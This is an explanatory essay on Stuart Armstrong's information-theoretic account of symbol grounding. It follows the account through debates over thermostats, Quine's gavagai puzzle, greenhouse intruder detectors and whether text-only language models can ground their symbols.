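# Stuart Armstrong's account of symbol grounding as information about the world

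## Armstrong's definition of a grounded symbol

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols inside a system can refer to things in the world and not only to other symbols. The word "rabbit" in someone's head, a temperature stored in a computer and the on/off state of a burglar alarm all seem to stand for something outside the system. Philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about what makes a symbol stand for something, and about whether machines can have such symbols. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then working on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed settling particular cases by measurement. On his account, an internal state is a symbol for a feature of the world to the degree that anyone who knew the state could predict the feature.

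Armstrong developed the account in posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, as part of an attempt to find models inside human brains. He had written about syntax (how symbols relate to one another) and semantics (what they refer to) before, in *Hedonium's semantic problem* (2015). The main posts ran as follows:

- September 2018: after a preparatory post on how definitions stretch to new cases, Armstrong gave his definition of a symbol in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*.
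- 24 September 2018: he applied it to "gavagai", the philosopher W. V. Quine's puzzle about whether a foreign word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit-part".
- 4 March 2019: he published two posts, one replacing the thermostat with a burglar alarm as the main example, the other on how to find the variables inside an agent.
- 24 August 2020: he separated knowing an agent's algorithm from also knowing which parts of it count as beliefs or preferences.
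- 23 November 2020: *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* recast grounding as a matter of one agent translating another's symbols into its own.
- 4 March 2021: he linked the account to a theorem about control systems.

### The quarrel over the thermostat

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, in which every entry leads to more Chinese characters. He argued that a computer that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position, and that its symbols have only the meaning people read into them.

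An earlier dispute concerned a much simpler device, the thermostat. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) held that a simple thermostat has three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also held that it has a goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy considered such descriptions legitimate if they convey the same information about a machine as they would about a person, and useful if they help someone predict the machine or repair it. He admitted that they add little for a thermostat, whose workings anybody can follow without mentioning beliefs, and he saw no need to credit it with understanding the concept "too cold".

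The philosopher John Searle rejected the idea that thermostats have beliefs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he asked readers to think hard about what it would take for a "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that any theory that denies this is false. Searle said he was asserting the point without argument. He worried that if thermostats have beliefs, then so do telephones and adding machines, and a science of the mind can no longer explain what sets minds apart.

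McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machinery, only to systems where doing so is the best way to express what one knows about them. For example, an adult who tells a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot has explained the device properly, in terms the child already has. He added that counting thermostats among believers was like counting 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody needs a number system to deal with such small cases, but the theory works better when it includes them.

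Armstrong first thought that the two men were using one word for two things, and that the separate terms "human-like beliefs" and "simplified beliefs" would settle their dispute. He then decided that this was too quick and that Searle had a point, because a concept has what he calls a web of connotations, the properties that go along with it in a given set of environments. In ordinary human life, for example, a good person is generally also loyal, considerate, kind and truthful, though no short definition of "good" lists all of these traits.

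Suppose someone has to extend the concept "good" to an AI that will look after an elderly relative. A narrow extension reduces the concept to one principle, such as maximising total welfare. A broad extension tries to keep all the properties associated with it. In ordinary life, much the same people count as good under both. The two can give different results for an unfamiliar agent in an unfamiliar situation, and only the broad extension gives the family much reason to expect kindness or any other property that nobody thought to write down.

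Armstrong reads McCarthy's "belief" as a narrow extension of the human concept and Searle's as a broad one. He thinks the unstated question in their dispute is whether a machine with beliefs in McCarthy's sense could reason as people do. Narrow definitions lose properties they don't list, and reasoning ability is that sort of property. Armstrong takes the failure of symbolic AI, which tried to build intelligence from explicit rules and symbols, as evidence that McCarthy's definition lost it. He does not think a reasoning machine needs nervous or superstitious beliefs, but some part of the web of properties around human belief may be necessary, and the more of it a machine has, the more likely it is to reason.

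Armstrong is a little hard on McCarthy when he reduces McCarthy's notion of belief to something inside the agent that varies with the truth of a proposition outside it. McCarthy also wanted a system's beliefs to include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, change sensibly as observations come in, be as consistent as possible, and help explain its actions as attempts to reach its goals. Co-variation alone is closer to the definition Armstrong went on to give than to McCarthy's.

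### Prediction within a set of environments

That definition borrows two measures from information theory, which counts uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A question whose answer is nearly certain has much less, and a settled question has none. Let x be a feature of the world and X a quantity inside an agent. The entropy H(x) is the uncertainty about x before anyone looks inside the agent. The conditional entropy H(x|X) is the uncertainty about x that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. The mutual information I(X;x) is the difference between them, the number of bits that learning X removes:

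I(X;x) = H(x) − H(x|X)

It is zero when X and x are unrelated, and it reaches its maximum, H(x), when X settles x completely.

*Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* offers a solution that Armstrong calls "derisively simple". A variable X inside an agent A is a symbol for a variable x, in a set of environments E, if and only if knowing X allows one to predict x well within E. Either high mutual information between X and x or low conditional entropy of x given X could be used to test whether X predicts x well.

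The two tests, low conditional entropy and high mutual information, can disagree, though Armstrong does not mention this. If an intruder comes one night in a thousand, H(x) is only about 0.011 bits. An alarm with a dead battery leaves the conditional entropy at the same 0.011 bits, which looks excellent even though the alarm carries no information about intruders. Mutual information is the better reading, because a good prediction has to depend on X.

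The definition includes the set of environments E because disputes about machine understanding tend to be about where a system fails. Someone claims that a device represents temperature and points to a case where it gets the temperature right. A critic produces another situation, in which the device gets it wrong, and concludes that it never really understood. Armstrong observes that the critic has appealed to error, which can be checked. It therefore makes sense to record where the device fails and where it does not. Whether X is a symbol for x depends on the environments in E, so they must be specified before the question can be answered.

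The definition also makes grounding a matter of degree in two ways. X may carry more or fewer bits about x within a fixed E, and it may keep carrying them across a narrow or wide range of environments.

Before accusing an agent of misunderstanding, a critic should also check that x has a clear value in the chosen environment. "Natural" clearly applies to an oak tree and not to an aircraft carrier, but it is unclear whether it applies to a cow whose form results from selection pressures that people foresaw but did not intend. In Armstrong's view, an agent that has trouble classifying the cow has not misunderstood anything, because the question has no definite answer.

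### Five ways to watch a greenhouse

In an example from March 2019, Armstrong describes a greenhouse that starts out empty. The world feature x is whether any human is inside. Five detectors monitor the greenhouse, each with an internal variable that is supposed to track x.

| Detector | How it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Door alarm | Sounds when the opening door breaks a circuit | An intruder uses a window; wind or an earthquake opens the door |
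| Heat camera | Sounds at anything of roughly human size and warmth | An intruder sprays the lens with paint that blocks infrared; a bear walks in |
| Human guard | Looks in from time to time | An intelligent adversary confuses or overwhelms the guard |
| Resourceful human | Spends ample time and money on nothing else, adding alarms, cameras and crowds of onlookers | A still more capable adversary |
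| Superintelligent robot | Does the same with far greater intelligence | Extremely contrived environments |

A naive burglar who walks in through the door sets off everything. All five variables are then good symbols for x, and the definition gives no reason to rank the robot above the alarm. Differences between the variables appear when E includes a wider range of environments.

The door alarm shows how widening E can change what a variable is best described as a symbol for. Suppose, using invented figures rather than Armstrong's, that there is an intruder on half of all nights, so H(x) is 1 bit. If every intruder uses the door and nothing else opens it, the alarm sounds exactly when an intruder is inside, and it carries the full 1 bit of information about x.

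If half of the intruders climb through a window without setting off the alarm, it sounds on a quarter of nights, always with an intruder present. It is silent on the other three quarters, and an intruder is present on one in three of those nights. A one-in-three chance has an entropy of about 0.92 bits, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92, or about 0.69 bits. The alarm carries the other 0.31 bits.

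The door circuit breaks on a quarter of nights, so its entropy is about 0.81 bits. The alarm removes all of that uncertainty but leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty about intruders, so it is a better symbol for the circuit than for intruders. If the wind also opens the door on a quarter of the nights without an intruder, the alarm's information about intruders drops to about 0.05 bits, while its information about the circuit rises to 0.95 bits.

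These calculations also needed probabilities for the environments in E, which the definition leaves out. A set only lists the possible situations, and mutual information depends on how often each one occurs. If one burglar in a hundred had used the window, instead of one in two, the alarm would have scored nearly a full bit over the same set. Armstrong in effect supplied some probabilities when he compared the five detectors. He would start from a prior that favours simple environments, update it on the world being roughly as people believe it to be, and then ask how probable the environments are in which each detector tracks x. He was willing to bet that these probabilities would rise in order from the door alarm to the robot, which is reasonable, though he offers no proof.

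The ranges of reliability have an order, but a wider range does not always contain the narrower ones. An intruder who paints over the camera and then walks in through the door evades the camera but sets off the alarm. Someone disguised as a table may fool the guard but still show up on the camera as a warm body. A manipulation tailored to the resourceful human's personality might not work on the guard.

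Even the robot can fail in environments where the door alarm works. It runs on some computable procedure, and Armstrong appeals here to the No Free Lunch theorems, which state that no method of prediction beats every other across all possible environments. For example, an environment could contain a copy of the robot's program and let an intruder in exactly when the program is about to report an empty greenhouse. The robot would always be wrong, but the door alarm would still work if the intruder always used the door. Such a world is absurdly contrived but possible, and a similar one exists for any computable agent, so no computable agent has a perfectly grounded symbol for anything. Armstrong reaches the same conclusion from the vagueness of "human" and "greenhouse" in borderline cases. Perfect grounding therefore cannot be what distinguishes people from machines.

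Armstrong first made the argument with temperature, but dropped the example because people are poor at sensing it. In a laboratory, a thermostat's internal variable tracks the temperature well. If someone leaves its thermometer in the sun or swaps the wire that runs into it, the variable still tracks the current in the wire but no longer tracks the temperature. A motivated person would move the thermometer into the shade. A very clever adversary would fool that person too, and Armstrong accepts that people may not truly understand temperature in such conditions. He still sees a difference, because the person might correct the mistake if given the right information, whereas no information would correct the thermostat.

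McCarthy's example of a candle near a thermostat is physically nearly the same as the thermometer in the sun. McCarthy takes the thermostat to have a false belief about the room, whereas on Armstrong's definition its variable was never much of a symbol for the room's temperature. The definition has no separate category for a symbol that is about x but wrong. Errors lower the variable's score as a symbol for x, and with enough of them it counts as a symbol for something else, such as the current.

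Armstrong also maintains that poor correlation is the real reason Searle denies beliefs to thermostats. This explanation does not fit Searle's argument. Searle considered a computer inside a robot with a television camera for eyes and working arms and legs, and replied that these causal links to the world add nothing to its understanding. He would have denied beliefs even to a thermostat that was right in every environment. He wanted the difference between minds and other things to be intrinsic to the system, and reliability is a relation between a system and its surroundings. Armstrong replaces Searle's question with a clearer one that an experiment can answer, but this leaves Searle's own question unanswered.

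Harnad would object to Armstrong's use of the word "symbol". He reserved it for tokens that combine with other tokens under explicit rules, in a system that is interpretable as a whole, and he wrote that an isolated chunk cannot be symbolic. His example was the thermostat, which behaves in accordance with a rule but does not represent that rule anywhere. A door alarm's single on/off state would not count as a symbol for him, however well it predicts. The two accounts overlap one level below symbols. Harnad wanted to ground elementary symbols in learned feature detectors that reliably distinguish members of a category, such as horses, from everything they might be confused with, and Armstrong's definition is in effect a way of grading such detectors.

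### Good regulators and their models

In March 2021 Armstrong connected the greenhouse to a result from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in some desired condition, and a good one is, among other things, no more complicated than the job requires. Armstrong informally loosened the claim to say that every decent regulator must include a model of what it regulates.

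The five detectors can be ranked by the quality of their models. The door alarm models only a break in a circuit, and the builder's wiring connects that break with burglars. To do as well as it does, the robot must model the many ways intruders might try to fool it. An opponent would need even better models of the greenhouse, the robot and their surroundings to beat the robot with little effort, while a less intelligent opponent would need much more brute force. Armstrong suggests that one could even define greater intelligence as the better use of better models.

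In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than its slogan, because the proof covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. Armstrong's looser version drops that condition. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove a replacement that covers all good regulators, in a setting where an agent and its environment affect each other step by step with no randomness. An observer first decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of successful combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

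The observer can use that collection to interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it. Because the actual pair of agent state and environment state always remains in the collection, these beliefs stay consistent with each new sensor reading. Every good regulator therefore has a model, but only in the sense that an observer can interpret it as having one. An observer with a different notion of success might attribute a different model to the same system.

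The model can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which does its job perfectly and has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Armstrong's measure distinguishes the two. A variable with only one possible value has no entropy, and therefore no mutual information with anything, so the doorstop contains no symbols even though it regulates well.

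A detector cannot work that way, because detecting x means having a state that changes when x changes. This follows from the task itself and requires no theorem about regulators. Armstrong makes the larger claim that a detector that keeps working against clever intruders must contain a rich model of their tricks. This is plausible, but neither Conant and Ashby's theorem nor its replacement establishes it.

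## How far correlation fixes what a symbol means

An internal variable usually correlates with several things at once. When every intruder uses the door, the door alarm predicts a broken circuit and an intruder equally well, so correlation gives no reason to prefer either reading. Quine raised the same difficulty about words, and argued that no amount of further evidence could decide between some readings.

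### Quine's rabbit and Armstrong's reply

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist studying a language nobody had translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that it means "rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations and seeing whether the speaker agrees. Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the whole pattern of sensory stimulation that would prompt a speaker to agree or disagree with it.

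Quine thought this method worked for "Gavagai" as a one-word sentence, where the linguist faces only the ordinary uncertainty of induction. But it can't settle which objects "gavagai" is true of as a term. They might be rabbits, brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or undetached parts of rabbits, and the speaker would agree in exactly the same situations in each case. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one.

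The linguist must decide which local expression means "is the same as" before asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answers suggest that "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits if the linguist translates an expression that way, but to stages of rabbits if the linguist translates it as "is a stage of the same animal as". Quine argued that translators can keep making such compensating adjustments, so that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other. He wrote that for such choices there is no "objective matter to be right or wrong about".

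This claim is stronger than saying that the linguist lacks evidence. George (2014) explains in *Quine's Indeterminacy* that Quine took "their word refers to rabbits" to mean only that a manual pairing their word with "rabbit" fits their behaviour. If several manuals fit equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct.

Philosophers dispute whether such rival manuals exist. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, takes up a debate that includes both counterexamples proposed by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor and attempts to repair Quine's argument. A brown rabbit with one white foot illustrates a possible problem for the argument. If "gavagai" refers to undetached rabbit parts, speakers who see the foot should agree to "white gavagai". If they refuse, a defender of the parts manual has to change the translation of "white" too, perhaps to "part of a white animal".

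Armstrong replied in September 2018 that the puzzle poses no real problem once one looks at what the speaker's brain state predicts. Let G be the state that becomes active when the speaker says "gavagai". His argument goes in four steps:

1. Compare "a rabbit is there" with "a storm is coming tonight". With enough observations, G will turn out to predict one better than the other, so an experiment can choose between them.
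2. Compare "a rabbit is there" with "an undetached rabbit-part is there". If no environment that the speaker would typically meet separates these, G is a symbol for both, and they are synonyms.
3. A very unusual environment might separate them. It would then be unclear whether G had meant one of them all along or the speaker was extending the word to a new case.
4. The speaker may have other internal variables, one for "part of an animal" and one for "undetached". Researchers could check whether these become active along with G. The result would show how the speaker's concepts connect with one another, without changing what G predicts about the world.

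Quine would accept the first step, which is his own ordinary induction. Armstrong's version also removes a complication. Quine imagined a local rabbit-fly that helps people recognise a rabbit they can barely see. A glimpse of the fly would prompt the speaker to agree to "Gavagai" but not the linguist to agree to "Rabbit", so the two sentences would differ in stimulus meaning. Armstrong compares G with rabbits instead of with sensory stimulation, so on his measure the speaker who uses the fly is simply better at detecting rabbits.

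The two differ at the second step. An undetached rabbit-part is always part of a rabbit, so for practical purposes one is present exactly when the other is, and G carries the same number of bits about each. Counting need not distinguish them, even though one rabbit has many parts, because relabeling a variable's values one for one does not change mutual information. If every rabbit had exactly twenty parts, a brain state that tracked the number of rabbits would carry just as much information about the number of parts.

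Armstrong's "synonyms" are therefore sentences that are true on the same occasions. Quine had already granted that the two translations are synonyms in this sense, but he was asking what the term applies to. "There is exactly one gavagai here" can be true if gavagais are rabbits and false if they are rabbit-parts, so Quine would not call the translations synonymous. Armstrong sets aside the question of what the term applies to. He and Quine agree that nothing in the speaker's dealings with rabbits favours "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit-part", but they draw different conclusions from this.

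The fourth step has more force against Quine, because it brings in evidence that he left out. Quine did consider someone who insists that a bilingual person's brain must contain the right translation. He replied that this would show only that the person has a private manual in their nerves, and that another bilingual could have a different one while speaking both languages in the same way. Armstrong's test also depends on knowing that a certain brain state stands for "part", which raises the original problem again for that state. Still, a rival manual has to fit each extra variable, so brain data might eliminate many rivals, though more than one could survive.

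### Black cats and white dogs

*Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* describes a version of the puzzle for machines. Someone trains a neural network on pictures of black cats and white dogs, believing it will learn to tell the animals apart, but it may only learn to tell black from white. Armstrong holds that the question of which distinction it has learned has no real meaning within the training environment, where the output is equally a symbol for "black", for "cat" and for a mixture of the two.

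The numbers bear this out. Suppose that half of the training pictures show black cats and half show white dogs. Colour and species are then the same variable under two names, and any perfect classifier carries 1 bit about each. Differences appear on an even mix of black cats, white cats, black dogs and white dogs:

| What the output responds to | Training: colour / species | Even mix: colour / species |
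|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1 bit / 1 bit | 1 bit / 0 bits |
| Species only | 1 bit / 1 bit | 0 bits / 1 bit |
| Black and cat together | 1 bit / 1 bit | 0.31 bits / 0.31 bits |

A single white cat distinguishes the species detector from the other two, and a white cat is easier to find than a rabbit-part without a rabbit. Armstrong's third step is also less troubling here than it was for the speaker, because a trained network with fixed weights already has a definite response to a white cat before anyone shows it one. The test reveals that response, whereas a person faced with a strange case may decide on the spot.

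Terms that are synonyms in one environment can stop being synonyms in another, and the properties associated with a concept also change over time. Armstrong notes that "has fur" is less strongly tied to "cat" than it once was. The link between "cat" and "gives birth to live young" may also weaken if most cats come from artificial wombs within a century or so.

### Choosing the variables

In these examples, someone has already picked the internal variable X and the world feature x. In *Finding the variables* (March 2019), Armstrong showed that picking either one by searching for the highest correlation goes wrong.

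A guard looks into the greenhouse, and X is the guard's belief about whether an intruder is inside. A nearby waterfall is so chaotic that it is never in exactly the same state twice. An observer lists every state the waterfall was in when the guard believed there was an intruder, and defines x as "the waterfall is in one of the listed states". X then correlates perfectly with x, a feature of the waterfall. Armstrong credits the idea to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who used a waterfall to argue that sufficiently elaborate definitions let one find almost any computation in almost any complicated object.

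The correlation here comes entirely from the list. After a thousand nights, the list has to assign a meaning to each of a thousand waterfall states separately, so it contains the guard's entire record and is no help with the next night. Armstrong therefore requires that the definition of x be simple and make sense to someone who knows nothing about X. He allows some exceptions. If a person has a variable for swans, it is worth testing against both "swan" and "white swan" to learn whether that person thinks of black swans as swans.

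Quine anticipated the suggestion that simplicity also settles the gavagai case, since "rabbit" is a simpler concept than "undetached rabbit-part". He accepted linguists' habit of assigning short words to whole, conspicuous objects, as long as nobody mistook it for a law about how people speak.

The search for X goes wrong in a different way. A superintelligence with access to everything a person's senses take in could estimate the air temperature far more accurately than the person's own feeling that "it feels kinda hot/cold in here". Its estimate is a function of the person's internal state, so it is a candidate for X, and it would be more accurate than every variable the person actually uses.

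A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, shows why. Let S be the complete record of an agent's senses, past and present. If the agent computes X from S, without any other source of information about x, then

I(X;x) ≤ I(S;x)

Processing can keep or lose information about x but never add any. The raw record therefore scores at least as high as any belief the agent forms from it. An observer who calculates the exact probability of x given S gets the highest possible score. Suppose the guard is too absorbed in a novel to notice a burglar breaking a window. The sound still reaches the guard's ears, and a suitable reading of the auditory nerve would reveal the burglar. Someone looking for the internal variable with the highest score would pick that reading and conclude that the guard had detected the burglar.

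Armstrong concludes that X should come from how people use the concept. For a computer program, that can mean starting with the named variables. For a person, it can mean looking for the parts of the brain that respond to the question "Are you feeling hot?" and the parts that produce the answer "yes". People who feel hot usually say so, which is good evidence about where to look, but Armstrong does not want to equate the feeling with the answer.

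Some cases remain unclear. A person who trains at estimating temperature may develop a new internal estimate that they can consciously consult and write down. An untrained person can also estimate the temperature, adjusting for a fever or for having just come in from the cold, but may construct the number only to answer the question. Someone else may have an accurate gut feeling about whom to trust but rarely use it. Armstrong finds it hard to say whether that feeling is a separate variable or a weak input to the person's conscious judgement.

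Armstrong sums up the lesson as "Investigation, not optimisation". Once other considerations have fixed X and x, their correlation answers a factual question. He judges that a feeling of heat is not really a good estimate of temperature, that a trained person's guess is a somewhat good one, and that the sense that someone else is in the room is a very good guide to whether someone is there. If the investigator adjusts X or x to raise the score, the search leads to the auditory nerve or the waterfall, and a high score is no longer evidence of what the agent believes.

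This sets him apart from philosophers who define content by the strongest correlation. Johan Heemskerk argues that cognitive neuroscientists implicitly use such a theory, in which a representation is about the item in the environment that it shares the most mutual information with. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object to related theories by Marius Usher and Chris Eliasmith that the strongest correlate will usually be too close to the brain. A region of the visual system that responds to faces correlates even better with activity at earlier stages of vision, so on these theories it would represent that activity instead of faces. The data processing inequality supports the objection, because in a simple causal chain the nearer cause always shares at least as much information with the brain's response as the more distant one does. Armstrong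 avoids the problem by asking only how well X predicts an x that somebody has already chosen.

### Symmetry, error, probabilities and borrowed meanings

Mutual information is symmetric, so an alarm carries as many bits about an intruder as the intruder carries about the alarm. Yet nobody thinks the intruder is a symbol for the alarm. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, makes this objection to the philosopher Dan Lloyd's theory, which starts from the condition that one event changes the probability of another. If a changes the probability of b, then b also changes the probability of a. But Fred does not represent the name "Fred", even though the name represents him.

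Fred Dretske's earlier theory avoids this problem because it requires the represented event to be certain given the signal, which can be true in one direction without being true in the other. Under this requirement, though, a signal can never be wrong. Lloyd tried to restore a direction by saying that b depends on a if a is more probable given b than b is given a. This works for an alarm that misses some intruders but never sounds without one. But if an oversensitive alarm catches every intruder and also sounds for bears, the rule wrongly implies that the intruder depends on the alarm.

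Armstrong can reply that his definition already has a direction, since X has to be inside an agent and x is the thing to predict. That handles the greenhouse example but leaves open what counts as an agent. Aizawa describes a row of dominoes that meets all of Lloyd's conditions. One domino knocks over two others, which together knock over a fourth, which sets off a chain that starts a motor. The fall of the fourth domino carries information about the first, but only in the way that uneven wear on a tyre carries information about a misaligned wheel. Artiga and Sebastián argue more generally that everything with causes carries information about them, so information alone cannot explain why only some states are representations.

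Mann (2023) gives a better reply in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*. He concedes that mutual information cannot distinguish a signal from any other correlate, but points out that communication theory also models a sender and a receiver with a shared task. The signal represents what the receiver needs to know to succeed at the task. This gives representation a direction and excludes the tyre, but it relies on what the signal is for, and Armstrong's definition does not mention purpose.

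The definition also lacks a notion of purpose, which it needs to account for error. Suppose an electrician wires the greenhouse alarm backwards, so that it sounds whenever the greenhouse is empty and goes silent when someone enters. It is wrong every time, yet it has the same mutual information with intruders as an alarm that is always right, since neither leaves any uncertainty about x. Armstrong could fairly answer that the backwards alarm does contain a symbol for intruders, which anyone who knows about the wiring can read. The alarm is wrong because of a convention about what the sound means. The same is true of Mann's example of coin tosses. If 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails, the signal 101 means heads, tails, heads. A receiver who reverses the code gets every toss wrong, even though the signal still carries the same amount of information.

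Artiga and Sebastián offer a harder case than a backwards code, the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose that a predator's "bee" state has a 0.6 probability of responding to either insect, and that 60% of the insects are droneflies. When the state is active, the insect is usually a dronefly. The predator still avoids it, which makes sense only if the state means something like "bee" or "danger". If the state meant whichever insect it correlated with better, killing some bees could change its meaning.

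Armstrong does not have to choose a single meaning. He could say that the predator's state is a good symbol for "bee-like insect" and a poor one for "bee", which seems right for a simple animal. It is less convincing for people, who have a concept of bees and may apply it to droneflies most of the time. Such people are mistaken about bees, and a low score does not show that. At the end of *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Armstrong promises to deal with incorrect beliefs as well as the choice of variables, but *Finding the variables* covers only the variables. Artiga and Sebastián think the missing ingredient is function, meaning what a state is there to do, and the example of the backwards alarm suggests the same.

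The dronefly case also depends on how common each insect is, which the set E leaves out. Frequencies also affect how much information the colour detector from the table carries about species. If the four kinds of animal are equally common, it carries none. If 49% of the pictures show black cats, 49% show white dogs and the other two kinds make up 1% each, it carries about 0.86 bits, even though the set of possible pictures is the same.

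Armstrong compared the greenhouse detectors using a prior that favours simple environments, but that prior is only a partial remedy. An environment's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and nobody can calculate such a prior for real greenhouses. For many purposes, it is enough to list the environments in which X fails. Probabilities matter only when someone has to weigh one failure against another.

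The remaining objection rests on a condition that Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, call zero semantic commitment. Under this condition, an artificial agent may ground its symbols using its own resources, such as its sensors and computing power, but nobody may build meanings into it in advance or supply them from outside. Taddeo and Floridi had previously found that all eight proposed solutions they examined broke this rule. Armstrong's definition also seems to break it, because a human observer who already understands "intruder" and "greenhouse" chooses x, picks out X and specifies the environments.

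The best reply to Taddeo and Floridi is that they ask a different question from Armstrong's. They want to know how an agent could develop meanings by itself, while Armstrong asks whether a given symbol is well grounded for a given concept, and complains that earlier work neglected this question. An observer needs concepts to measure a correlation, but the alarm can track intruders without the observer. On this reading, the definition is a test for grounding. Armstrong went further and called it a solution to the symbol grounding problem, which it is not by Taddeo and Floridi's standard.

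Their own proposal begins with an agent's actions. They describe a robot made of two machines. The first moves around a laboratory, and each kind of action or sensor input puts it into a particular internal state. The second operates on those states and attaches symbols to them. At the start, a symbol's meaning is the internal state that goes with an action such as turning left, so nobody has to supply a meaning. The robot also has light sensors, and the first machine enters the same state in every dark part of the laboratory. This correlation between darkness and an internal state is the kind Armstrong measures, and his test would show how well it holds outside the laboratory.

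## Whether text alone can ground a language model's symbols

Unlike Taddeo and Floridi's robot, a language model trained only on text has no sensors and receives only symbols that people chose. In 2020 Armstrong described what such text can convey to a reader, and forecast that models trained on it would level off near the best human ability.

### An encyclopaedia in Linear A

Armstrong imagines E, a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. A much shorter document, R, gives a few texts in both Linear A and English, like a Rosetta Stone. E contains far more information than R, but an English reader can make almost no use of E until they have R.

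In his notation, the world has features F_W, such as whether a rabbit is present, and a probability distribution over them, Q_W. The author of the encyclopaedia, A, has a set of features F_A with names in Linear A. A grounding map, g_A: F_W → F_A, takes each feature of the world to A's own version of it. A knows Q_W and writes much of it down in the terms of F_A. The reader, B, has a different map, g_B: F_W → F_B, which leads to English terms. R gives B the combination

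g_B ∘ g_A⁻¹ : F_A → F_B

which goes from a Linear A term back to the world and from there to an English term. Armstrong calls Q syntax because it only relates features to one another. The map g is the semantics.

Now replace the book with E′, a random text with the same amount of information in the entropy sense. Some key R′ might still turn E′ into a true encyclopaedia, but Armstrong points out that R′ would have to contain essentially all the information about the world itself. He gives no proof, but there is a short one. E′ is independent of the world W, so reading it alone removes no uncertainty about W, and therefore

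I(W; E′,R′) = I(W; R′|E′) ≤ H(R′)

The key must hold at least as many bits as the knowledge it unlocks. This limit does not apply to E because its author had already put the knowledge into it. A word-for-word key to a vocabulary of 10,000 words needs about 118,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes, however long the encyclopaedia is.

The syntax also gives evidence about the semantics. Suppose B suspects that "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and that "snark" means "fur". Let p = Q_A(snark|gavagai), the probability that A assigns to snark when gavagai is present. If p is close to 1, "gavagai" probably means "rabbit", and if p is close to 0, it probably means "cooked meal". To use invented numbers, suppose B starts out thinking the two meanings equally likely, and expects fur in 95% of scenes with a rabbit and 5% of scenes with a meal. One scene with both gavagai and snark makes "rabbit"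 19 times as likely as "cooked meal", and a second, independent scene raises that to 361 times.

This relies on the guess about "snark". If it meant "hot", a p close to 1 would favour the meal instead. B can separate the two readings only by using more of A's symbols, since a translation has to fit all of their probabilities at once. Even then, some ambiguity can remain. If A has only seen white rabbits, "gavagai" may mean "white rabbit", or it may mean "rabbit" while A also believes that all rabbits are white. Armstrong notes that A would behave much the same in both cases, at least until a brown rabbit appears.

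### Translating without a key

A commenter on the post objected that a large enough book can be translated without a key. The commenter argued that E already contains nearly all the information needed for translation, because it describes a world that the reader shares, and that R only provides a small link between two languages, from which the reader works out the rest.

Research on translation without paired examples supports this up to a point. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers assigned to words so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Alexis Conneau and colleagues (2017) computed embeddings for different languages from separate texts, then searched for a rotation that would align one language's embeddings with another's. Their method ranked the right Spanish word first for about 82% of English test words. Anders Søgaard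 and colleagues (2018) found that it failed almost completely between English and Estonian or Finnish, whose grammar is very different from that of English.

Rishi Jha and colleagues did something similar for whole passages in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They translated one AI model's embeddings into another's without using any passage that both models had embedded. The translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

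The commenter is therefore largely right about B, who knows English and has seen rabbits. But for a language model that has only ever had E, both books are ungrounded, and aligning them would only give it a dictionary from one to the other. Harnad made this point in 1990 about people who decipher ancient scripts, who succeed because they start with a first language and experience of the world.

### The forecast about GPT-n

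Armstrong applied this reasoning to GPT-n, meaning GPT-3, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2020, and its successors. He wrote that their symbols were "almost certainly ungrounded". His argument runs as follows:

1. To write like a human, a program might need a full understanding of physics, biology and other sciences, or a simpler model of human text might be enough. The success of GPT-3 suggests the latter, because it is not plausible that GPT-3 models its human authors from electrons upwards.
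2. Call the simpler model M_s, and a full physical model of humanity and its surroundings M_p. As long as M_s works, nothing pushes the program towards M_p. A push could come from reinforcement learning (training by reward), from the program's objective function, or from people who rank its outputs or change its code.
3. For the program to reach M_p, two things must be true. M_p must be significantly better than M_s, and moving towards M_p must bring enough improvement along the way for the program to find the path. Armstrong thinks the first may be true and the second is very unlikely.
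4. GPT-n will therefore not ground its symbols, and its abilities will stay comparable to those of humans.

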